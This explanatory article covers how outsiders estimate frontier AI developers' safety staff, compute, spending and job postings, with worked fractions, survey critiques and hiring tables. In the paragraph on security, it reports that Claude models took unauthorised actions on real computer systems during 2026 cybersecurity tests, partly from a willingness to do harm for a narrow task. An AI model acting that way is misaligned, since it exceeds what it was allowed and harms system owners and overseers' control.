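# How Outsiders Estimate What Frontier AI Developers Spend on Safety: Staff, Compute, Money and Papers

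## What counts as safety work, and who pays for it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Most of them pay people to make those models safer. This work includes basic research, for example on whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended, and routine tasks, such as blocking customers who want help with a cyberattack. The companies rarely publish the staff, computing power or money they devote to it, so outsiders estimate the amounts from staff profiles, job postings, papers and occasional company figures.

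Estimates of how much a developer spends on safety depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, 400 of whom work on its most advanced models, and 40 of those 400 research how to keep advanced AI under control. These safety researchers could correctly be described as 1% of the workforce or as 10% of the staff working on the most advanced models.

### The safety share as a fraction

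A safety share is the amount of something (staff, computing power, money or papers) that goes to safety, divided by the total amount of the same thing. Estimates can be compared only if the estimators state what they count as safety and what they include in the total.

The main choice in counting safety work is whether to define it narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers technical research on keeping advanced AI under control and acting as its makers intend. This includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. The broad definition adds misuse filters, content moderation, security, safety policy and similar operational work.

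Published definitions need not match either one exactly. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. This definition is wider than alignment but excludes repairs to systems already in use, technical measures against model theft, and the use of AI to strengthen defences elsewhere in society, though they regard all three as potentially valuable. The definition is still fairly narrow, and a company that put most of its effort into security would appear to do little safety work in an estimate based on it.

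The denominator matters just as much. Suppose the imaginary developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,600 are technical staff, and 160 people in broad safety work, including the 40 researchers.

| Measured against | Narrow safety research | Broad safety work |
|---|---|---|
| All staff (4,000) | 40 people, 1% | 160 people, 4% |
| Technical staff (1,600) | 40 people, 2.5% | 120 people, 7.5% |
| Staff who work on frontier models (400) | 40 people, 10% | 60 people, 15% |

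The broad count gets smaller further down the table because content moderators and policy staff are not technical employees, and many security engineers never work on frontier models. Everyone counted in the numerator must also be counted in the denominator, so dividing all 160 by 400 would give a meaningless 40%.

Total staff is usually the easiest of these numbers to find, but it changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the developer hires 2,000 salespeople, its narrow share drops from 1% to 0.67% while the same 40 people do the same work. Most readers want to know how the effort to make models safer compares with the effort to make them more capable. Dividing by the number of people who work on frontier models comes closest to showing this, but outsiders can seldom tell who those people are.

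The same choice arises with computing power, or compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. That research and development total excludes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. If serving customers took half of all the company's compute (a made-up proportion), including it would lower the 6% to 3%. But some safety work, broadly defined, runs on the customer side, such as filters that screen requests for misuse, and an estimator who included customer compute in the total would also have to count those filters as safety work.

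### Disputed cases

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the most consequential case, because there is so much of it. A key technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues count it as safety work, in a category that also includes more experimental ways of supervising models whose work people struggle to judge. That category contains 31 of their 80 papers.

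A team's name is not enough to show how much of its work is safety work. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic says the team of that name trains its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and develops the assistant's persona. Counting the whole team as safety staff therefore includes some product development. Under the definitions above, routine training of a helpful assistant is capabilities research, while research on supervising models that people can no longer check is narrow safety research. The same person may do both in one week, and outsiders can only guess at the split.

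Interpretability poses the opposite problem because it starts as safety research and may then help the business. On its *Research* page, Anthropic calls it a foundation for AI safety, but an engineer who learns why a model goes wrong may also be able to fix a product. It makes sense to keep such research in the narrow count, because otherwise a company's safety share would fall whenever its safety research also helped its business. The risk is that a company relabels ordinary debugging as interpretability. Research on how AI affects its users is further from the core and fits the broad definition at most. Anthropic has a team for this too, and says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses the team's findings to improve its models and products.

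Security counts as safety work in the broad sense but not as safety research in the narrow sense. Protecting a dangerous model from theft prevents harm, but it also protects trade secrets, and banks do similar work. Some incidents involve both security and safety research. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An estimator would therefore have to count the repairs under both security and safety research.

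Whether to count doubtful work as safety or capabilities depends on what the estimate is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, they consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification and prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities, partly because companies might relabel their activities to escape a limit. A company that wants to look careful has an incentive to count the same work as safety. For compute at least, formal rules may reduce disagreement about classification, and Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a set in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

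### Inputs, outputs and results

People, compute and money are inputs to safety work, and papers and tools are its outputs. The goal is a safer model, and neither large inputs nor a long list of papers proves that a company has made one. A hundred researchers can spend a year on a method that fails, and a method that every developer adopts can come from a team of three.

Staff and compute figures are not interchangeable either. Safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still devote a small share of its compute to safety. Anthropic made this point about its own figure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

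Good marks for safety practices do not guarantee good results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed the first of the incidents described above. The disclosure is weak evidence against Anthropic, since a developer that tests less or publishes less would have had nothing to disclose.

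Anthropic defines success by results. The first of five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Progress towards that goal is hard to quantify, which is one reason outsiders count people and compute instead.

### Who pays for the work

The nine developers on the scorecard are funded in different ways. Four are part of larger companies, which distorts comparisons because a parent company may already employ the lawyers, moderators and security engineers that a stand-alone developer has to hire.

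Google DeepMind is the clearest case. DeepMind has been part of Google since 2014, and Google merged it with its other AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023, as Delaney and colleagues note. Google's parent, Alphabet, has long paid for AI out of its other business, chiefly advertising. In June 2026 Alphabet also announced its first sale of new stock since 2005, to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure and compute, according to a news brief that ran with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.

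Meta likewise keeps its AI lab in-house and pays for it mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing group, funds its Qwen models from those businesses. Its safety work is also spread across teams. The Future of Life Institute describes one layer in the Qwen team and another in Alibaba's security team, so a count of the Qwen team alone would miss part of it.

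xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The other five are independent developers, which rely on outside investment, public share sales and their own revenue. Rapid growth in revenue and funding has paid for rapid growth in compute at the two largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

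Anthropic grew on private investment and is now a listed company. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, and CBS News put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. The new shareholders did not gain control of the company. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board.

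OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By 1 December it had delayed the IPO to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had hoped for in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

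The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. The foundation held OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anyone who adds up OpenAI's safety spending must decide whether to count any safety grants from the foundation.

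Mistral, in Paris, has raised its money from outside investors, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

DeepSeek, also Chinese, was first funded by the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It took its first outside funding in June 2026, in a round of more than $7 billion in which Liang put in a controlling share, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. State-backed institutions took part in a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. In November, company registration records listed the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state telecom operators among the investors in what Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*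 calls the Series B round. DeepSeek had published no details of that round.

### Who uses the estimates

Different readers need different fractions. Someone who wants a job in safety research will care about the size of the safety research team, narrowly defined, and perhaps about how large it is compared with the group that builds the models.

For foundations and governments that fund research, a list of what companies already study is more useful than the share of research devoted to safety. Delaney and colleagues wrote with these funders in mind. Funders who know what companies are likely to research can avoid duplicating that work and can support approaches that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues add that their counts alone cannot identify good grants, because a neglected approach may also be unpromising.

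Legislators are mostly interested in compute, because a law could limit or tax it. Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition for use in legislation or voluntary commitments. Anthropic began publishing its own split partly to give governments a better view of AI development, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Investors took up the question more recently. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Its stockholders therefore have a reason to ask how much that purpose costs them, and an estimate in dollars is the most useful kind for them.

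## Counting safety staff from outside

Staff are the easiest safety input for outsiders to count, because researchers sign papers, keep professional profiles and sometimes talk to reporters after they quit. An outsider can produce a safety headcount for a frontier developer in about a week, but the results vary widely. Published figures for OpenAI range from 15 to about 200, even though those two figures are only eight months apart.

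### How to build a headcount

Outsiders start by listing the developer's safety teams, and their choice of teams largely decides whether the count is narrow or broad. Including the teams that write rules for the model's behaviour or investigate abusive customers, for example, makes it broad.

Outsiders next look for the people on those teams. Team pages supply some names, and safety papers supply more, since authors normally state their employer. LinkedIn and similar sites help find people who do not publish. Press reports and former staff are most useful for details that no public page shows, such as a team's size or a recent transfer.

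Suppose the imaginary developer with 4,000 employees lists 22 safety researchers on its team pages, and its recent safety papers have 31 in-house authors, 17 of whom are also on those pages. That makes 36 different people. Profiles and press reports add six more, but two of the 42 have since left, so 40 remain.

The counter then converts people into full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. If 28 of the 40 work only on safety and 12 spend half their time on it, the developer has 34 safety FTEs. Dividing 34 by 4,000 gives a safety share of 0.85%. The conversion to FTEs is usually the weakest step, because outsiders seldom know how employees divide their time.

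The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many people are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. In the example, 17 of the 31 authors, or 55%, appear on the team pages. If the team pages include 55% of all the safety researchers, the 22 names on them imply a total of about 40 (22 × 31 ÷ 17), four more than the two lists contain together. The calculation assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. But well-known researchers tend to be on both, and engineers who build internal tools may be on neither, so the true total is probably higher.

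### McAleese's survey of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the whole AI safety field in 2022 and again in September 2025. The 2025 survey covers universities, nonprofits, government bodies and companies. It estimates about 600 FTEs in technical safety research, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

Frontier developers account for about 15% of the technical total in McAleese's table, or 90 FTEs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a safety team at Meta. The UK AI Security Institute alone has 50. The table has no rows for xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers, but they may still have safety researchers.

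McAleese found organisations through Google and an AI research tool, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess". For the large developers, the guesses were based mainly on research agendas and publications, and covered teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

Several readers thought the developers' numbers were too low. One was surprised at how few researchers the table listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that each company had only a few full-time teams of this kind, but acknowledged that the figures might be underestimates because both companies had grown quickly. McAleese also acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which could add up to a significant number of full-time equivalents. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, at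 least a third above the number in the table.

A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected more broadly that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Some staff at those organisations do other work, but the reader expected the people missing from the survey to outnumber them. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. Such a person would not be in the survey. Counting only teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names leaves out similar people inside a developer.

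Overcounts turned up mainly among non-technical staff. The survey listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader from the centre said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation and offered to lower this one. The table of non-technical staff also lists 10 governance FTEs each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic.

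One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In the 2022 survey, McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, and in the 2025 survey at more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people missed earlier, the current total is probably 50% to 100% too low as well. McAleese accepted that adding organisations had raised the figures for earlier years, but said that a change in the model had also raised them. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 model assumes that each has been its present size since it was founded. Part of the upward revision therefore comes from a cruder model of the past, which weakens the reader's inference.

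That assumption also means the survey can't show whether developers' safety teams have grown. In the model, Google DeepMind has had 30 safety researchers since 2010. McAleese reported that technical FTEs grew 21% a year, but all the growth in a model like this comes from new organisations, so a developer that tripled its safety team would not affect the rate. Another reader compared the 21% with a guess that capabilities research grows 30% to 40% a year. If both rates were right, safety's share of AI researchers would be falling, but the 21% is too unreliable to support that conclusion for the developers.

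### Olson's count of four developers

The most widely quoted estimate of the share of staff in safety roles comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026). Olson compared the number of people in safety roles with the size of the companies. She called the result "a rough estimate" and suggested that everyone working on AI's safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

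According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an item on a news-curation site, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and that Olson's column doesn't define "safety role". The 373 could include any mix of alignment researchers, content moderators and policy staff.

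Mentat also cites about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but attributes these numbers only to unnamed reports. Olson may have used the same numbers, in which case the remaining 170 or so staff work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Comparing the four counts with total staff suggests that they may not use the same definition of safety staff. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *22 March 2026*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026. With 200 safety staff, its safety share would be 4.4%. The other three companies would have about 173 safety staff among roughly 6,500 employees, or 2.7%. Anthropic's share might still be higher than OpenAI's, because xAI has almost no safety staff and lowers the average for the three. But the OpenAI count may also be broader than those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which case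 the overall 3.4% combines figures that aren't comparable. Google DeepMind's total headcount is also uncertain, because it shares staff and services with the rest of Google.

### OpenAI: 15 people or 200

The figure of about 200 has a firmer origin than the rest of the 373. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, discussed the company's safety staff at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its live coverage, The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups that Kolter described:

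- the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- the preparedness team, which handles OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities
- the alignment team, which helps to train models in line with human values
- the model policy team, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

Most of this is broad safety work. McAleese's 15 covers only full-time technical research, which would include the alignment team and parts of the preparedness and safety systems teams, but not model policy or investigations. Adding McAleese's separate entry of 10 for governance brings OpenAI to 25, still an eighth of Kolter's number.

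Kolter's figure is about 13 times McAleese's. Three things contribute to the gap, and the size of each can be roughly estimated.

The difference in dates explains the least of the gap between the estimates. OpenAI grew by about half, from around 3,000 employees in 2025 to about 4,500 by March 2026. If its narrow safety research staff grew at the same pace, McAleese's figure of 15 would have become about 22.

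McAleese's figures are also low because they rely on publications and research agendas, which reveal only part of a team. The reader who corrected the Google DeepMind entry raised it by a third, and the reader who studied McAleese's revisions thought the field's true total could be up to twice the published one. Applying the same range of increases to OpenAI gives 30 to 45 people in narrow safety research by spring 2026.

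The rest of the gap, from 30 or 45 up to 200, would then come from differences in definition. These would account for a factor of between four and seven, much more than the date or the sources. This split depends on uncertain assumptions, and the correction for missing people is the least certain because it is based on figures for Google DeepMind and the field as a whole. If OpenAI had 100 people in narrow research, the definition would account for only a factor of two, and McAleese would have missed more than three-quarters of the team. A breakdown of the 200 by team would settle the question.

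The choice between 15 and 200 also changes the share for all four developers. The table uses 11,000 as the total throughout and assumes the 200 is part of Olson's 373.

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | xAI | Total | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's count, as Mentat gives it | 200 | About 170 | 2 or 3 | 373 | 3.4% |
| The same, with McAleese's figure for OpenAI | 15 | About 170 | 2 or 3 | 188 | 1.7% |
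| McAleese's figures only | 15 | 70 | No entry | 85 | 0.8% |

The middle row shows that replacing OpenAI's number alone halves the 3.4% share, but it mixes two definitions and so is not a sensible estimate. The bottom row is more consistent but somewhat low, because it divides safety staff from September 2025 by total staff from March 2026. If the four companies had 8,000 employees in September 2025 (a guess), McAleese's 85 safety staff would be 1.1% of them.

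Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, listed an even higher figure of 650 safety researchers at OpenAI in December 2025. An automated check on the site in March 2026 could not confirm the number. According to the source article, OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its safety team. The article mentioned about 1,000 employees who had received retention bonuses, but that total covered applied engineering, scaling and safety. The figure of 650 would put safety researchers at more than 20% of OpenAI's 2025 staff.

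### Figures and statements from inside

Company officials and employees know things that outsiders have to guess, but they also have reasons to give high or low counts. Kolter spoke at a trial in which Musk accused OpenAI of putting profit before safety, so a high number helped the company. People who have resigned in protest may tend to give low numbers.

The figures available for individual developers are a mixture of outside estimates and statements by people closer to the work.

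| Developer | Safety staff | Date | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical research |
| OpenAI | About 200 people | May 2026 | Kolter, at the trial | All safety teams |
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical research |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese | Technical research |
| Google DeepMind | 40 or more people | 2025 | A reader of McAleese's survey | Safety team |
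| Meta | 5 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese | Superintelligence alignment and safety team |
| xAI | 2 or 3 people | By spring 2026 | Unnamed reports, via Mentat | Safety team |

Only Kolter's number comes from someone speaking for a developer. Some companies have also answered a staffing question from the Future of Life Institute for its scorecard.

The most informative recent statement about safety staffing at Google DeepMind came from Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety and alignment team, in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Shah said his team already has plenty of ideas and the hard part is building them into Gemini, Google's main AI model. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements, such as speed or the number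 of languages the model speaks. The team therefore wants more software engineers who will get an obvious improvement into the product, and relatively fewer people who aim to write a paper about the ideal one. Shah also said Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

Shah's account is a reason to distrust McAleese's estimate of 30. An estimate based on published research will miss more of a team as its work shifts from research to implementation, even if the team is growing.

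McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic is old and counts safety staff narrowly. If Olson's 373 includes 200 people at OpenAI, and if Google DeepMind's team has stayed near 40, Anthropic would have about 130 safety staff. That is more than three times McAleese's figure, but it comes from subtracting numbers of uncertain origin, so it is too unreliable to quote as a count. Anthropic's own published figure, the 6% for one week in July 2026, is for compute rather than staff.

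xAI is the one developer for which all the evidence points to a very small team, although none of it is strong. In February 2026 Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that half of the company's founders had left, including the one who led research and safety. A news item on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC has former employees describing safety at xAI as "dead". That is a judgement by people who left and not a headcount, but it fits the reports of two or three safety staff. At that size the estimate is also fragile: one new hire would raise xAI's safety staff by a third or a half.

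Former OpenAI employees have been describing losses of safety staff for longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness" were becoming increasingly marginalised. He was already concerned about the company's culture before November 2023, when OpenAI fired and soon rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats at that time, which Kokotajlo said "sort of sealed the deal". Kokotajlo had a narrower group in mind than Kolter did in 2026. OpenAI could have lost many of those researchers and still have increased its safety staff as Kolter defined it, by hiring for guardrails and investigations. Whether OpenAI's safety staff has grown since 2024 may therefore depend on which group is counted.

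### Which way the errors go

Most mistakes in an outside headcount make the safety staff look smaller than it is.

The largest error is probably leaving out people who work on safety outside the safety teams. If 200 engineers at the imaginary developer each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they contribute 20 FTEs, half as much as the 40 dedicated researchers. None of them would appear on a safety team's page, and few would mention safety in a professional profile. The problem gets worse when safety work moves into the main product, as Shah describes at Google DeepMind.

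Generic job titles make even full-time safety researchers hard to identify. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. A search of profiles for the word "safety" will miss safety researchers with this title unless they describe their work in more detail. The search can also produce false matches, such as an employee who handles fire safety at a data centre, but these are easy to remove by hand.

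Leaving out contractors can make the safety share of staff look too low or too high. Developers pay outside workers to attack models before release, rate answers and review suspicious conversations, but staff figures rarely include them. The imaginary developer has 160 employees in broad safety work, or 4% of its staff. Suppose it also has 500 contractors. Counting them raises the share to 5.8% if 100 of them work on safety, and lowers it to 3.6% if none do. Leaving out contractors distorts narrow counts less, because developers mostly use their own employees for research.

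Departures cause two opposite errors. Old team pages and profiles still list people who have left, which inflates the count. But anyone who relies on the press will tend to subtract too many people, because it reports resignations but not replacements. In February 2026, for example, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff with a two-page public letter, which Tech Brew's *One exit after another* covered along with departures from OpenAI and xAI.

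Reorganisations are harder to correct for, and OpenAI had several in 2026. In February it dissolved its mission alignment team, which had seven members, according to Tech Brew. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed giving the members other roles. A counter who works from a list of teams would subtract seven people, or 3.5% of the 200, even though all seven may have stayed at the company. The announcement did not establish whether they still worked on safety. The team's name could also mislead a counter. OpenAI still had an alignment team in May, when Kolter described it in court, so anyone who took the February news to mean the end of alignment research at OpenAI would have removed the wrong group.

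*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a single vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A report a month later said that OpenAI had also broken up the preparedness team, one of the groups in Kolter's list, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team still existed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior people in the product teams now make decisions about dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has not named these people.

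A count by team would show a sharp fall after changes like these, even if everyone kept doing the same work. It is just as easy to miss a real fall, because a company can say that other teams have taken over a dissolved team's work, and an outsider cannot check how many hours they spend on it. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which OpenAI had closed earlier, but "some" could mean most of it or very little. The figure of about 200 for OpenAI therefore describes an organisation chart that changed within three months, and a new count would have to follow individual people instead of teams.

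Counts of total staff can go out of date even faster than counts of safety staff. According to the report that Evans cited, OpenAI planned in March 2026 to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, with hiring in every part of the company. If it reached 8,000 and still had 200 people working on safety, their share of the staff would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 355 people working on safety.

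## Reading job postings

Even a developer that keeps its staff numbers private has to advertise jobs. Its hiring page usually covers every department, so an outsider can count the safety roles and the total from the same list on the same day. But postings describe the people a company wants to hire, who may be a very different mix from the people it already employs. Labour researchers measure the two separately. For example, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses postings to measure demand for AI workers and worker profiles to measure current employment.

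### Collecting and sorting the roles

An outsider first copies every role open on a given day. This is easy to automate because many developers post openings through commercial hiring services that list them in a standard format. Roles advertised in several cities can be counted more than once by mistake. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) mapped the openings at six Chinese developers and divided each multi-city posting equally among its cities.

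The counter then sorts the roles by function, such as research, sales or safety. An AI model can sort hundreds of descriptions, but someone needs to check the results. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that Claude often mistook private companies for nonprofits, and used simple rules instead. Sorting roles is a different task, but it also has hard cases, such as an engineer who builds misuse filters and could go under either engineering or safety.

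The safety share of postings is the number of safety roles divided by the number of all open roles. To find a trend, researchers repeat the count later with the same categories. Companies delete old postings, so the comparison depends on saved copies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page now includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which Epoch AI updated on 25 November 2026.

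### Epoch AI's analysis of four developers

The best-documented analysis is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* by Denain and Hutcheson (Epoch AI, 2026). They collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. OpenAI had about 700, judging by their figure of 21 chip-design roles, or 3% of its list.

Their main finding is that "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work, rose over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase came from roles for technical staff who help customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

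Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The written findings include no share for safety. If the research category includes alignment and interpretability, those percentages are upper limits on narrow safety research. The actual shares are probably lower, since most research at both companies is presumably about something else. Broad safety work could make up a larger share of openings, because security engineers and abuse investigators would fall outside research.

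Growth in sales roles lowers safety's share of job postings, as it does in a count of staff. At Anthropic, non-sales roles fell from 83% to 69% of openings, so a safety category that started at 10% of openings and kept the same share of non-sales roles would have ended at 8.3%.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. They also couldn't tell how many people a company would hire through each posting.

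### The 708 roles and other counts

An earlier count, in the newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, includes more about safety, though mostly in words rather than numbers. It covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author collected and sorted the roles with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over a holiday, probably the one at the end of 2025.

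The author found the most safety openings at Anthropic, many of them for engineers on its Safeguards team, which builds protections into the product. OpenAI's safety openings were mostly in conventional security, and the author wrote that its alignment team was not publicly hiring. Google DeepMind had some safety roles, but none the author thought noteworthy. The article doesn't give the percentage of openings that were in safety at any of the three companies. Such a percentage would be hard to interpret, because the article counts alignment and interpretability as research, and its safety category combines AI safety with trust and safety (enforcing rules against abuse) and ordinary security engineering.

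The article also seems to sort some postings incorrectly. It lists Google DeepMind as the only one of the three with hardware openings, yet predicts a consumer device from OpenAI because OpenAI was advertising for camera engineers. The claim about OpenAI's alignment team is doubtful too. In August 2026, *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-tracking service FirstIn, listed an alignment researcher role that OpenAI had opened two years earlier. Unless OpenAI took the posting down for a while, it was online when the author counted.

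The main source for safety figures is an anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, which sorted 3,156 roles at 25 companies in May 2026. It classed about 30% of openings at Anthropic and 29% at OpenAI as sales. Denain and Hutcheson had similar figures two months earlier, which is some reason to trust the site's sorting. The shares below are approximate, and most use totals worked out from other percentages on the site.

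| Developer | Categories included | Open roles | Share of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| Anthropic | Safety and alignment, trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| Anthropic | Safety and alignment, trust and safety, legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |
| OpenAI | Trust and safety | 58 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment | 6 | 9% |

The site highlights the 21% for Anthropic, which it calls a "compliance cluster". That figure is too high even for broad safety work, because it includes company lawyers, who mostly do other things. The 15% is a reasonable figure for broad safety work, though it may leave out security engineers, and the 4% is the closest to narrow safety research. Google DeepMind's 9% is based on six postings out of fewer than 70, so one more safety posting would raise it by more than a percentage point.

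Job boards for people who want to work on AI safety save time because their editors have already picked out the relevant roles. On 11 November 2026, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed 39 openings in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the editors choose roles they think are worth recommending. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small study of safety organisations, collected postings directly from employers to avoid this selection bias. The bias could be large, since in July Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic just for preventing misuse, such as help with explosives, nuclear weapons or financial scams.

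### Why a share of postings is not a share of staff

A team's number of open roles depends on its size, how fast it hires and how long it takes to fill a job, so the 4% or 15% for Anthropic cannot be read as the share of its staff who work on safety.

A team has to hire enough people each year to cover its growth and replace those who leave. Multiplying the number of hires per year by the time each role stays open, in years, gives the number of roles open at any moment:

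open roles ≈ team size × (growth rate + departure rate) × time to fill a role

Suppose 100 of a developer's 2,000 staff (5%) work on safety. The safety team is growing faster than the rest of the company, and its roles take longer to fill because they require rare skills.

| | Safety | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 1,900 |
| Growth plus departures, per year | 60% | 40% |
| Hires needed per year | 60 | 760 |
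| Time to fill a role | 6 months | 3 months |
| Roles open at any moment | 30 | 190 |

Safety accounts for 30 of the 220 open roles, or about 14%, nearly three times its share of staff. The safety team hires at 1.5 times the rate of everyone else and takes twice as long to fill a role, so the ratio of safety to other roles is three times as high in the postings as among the staff.

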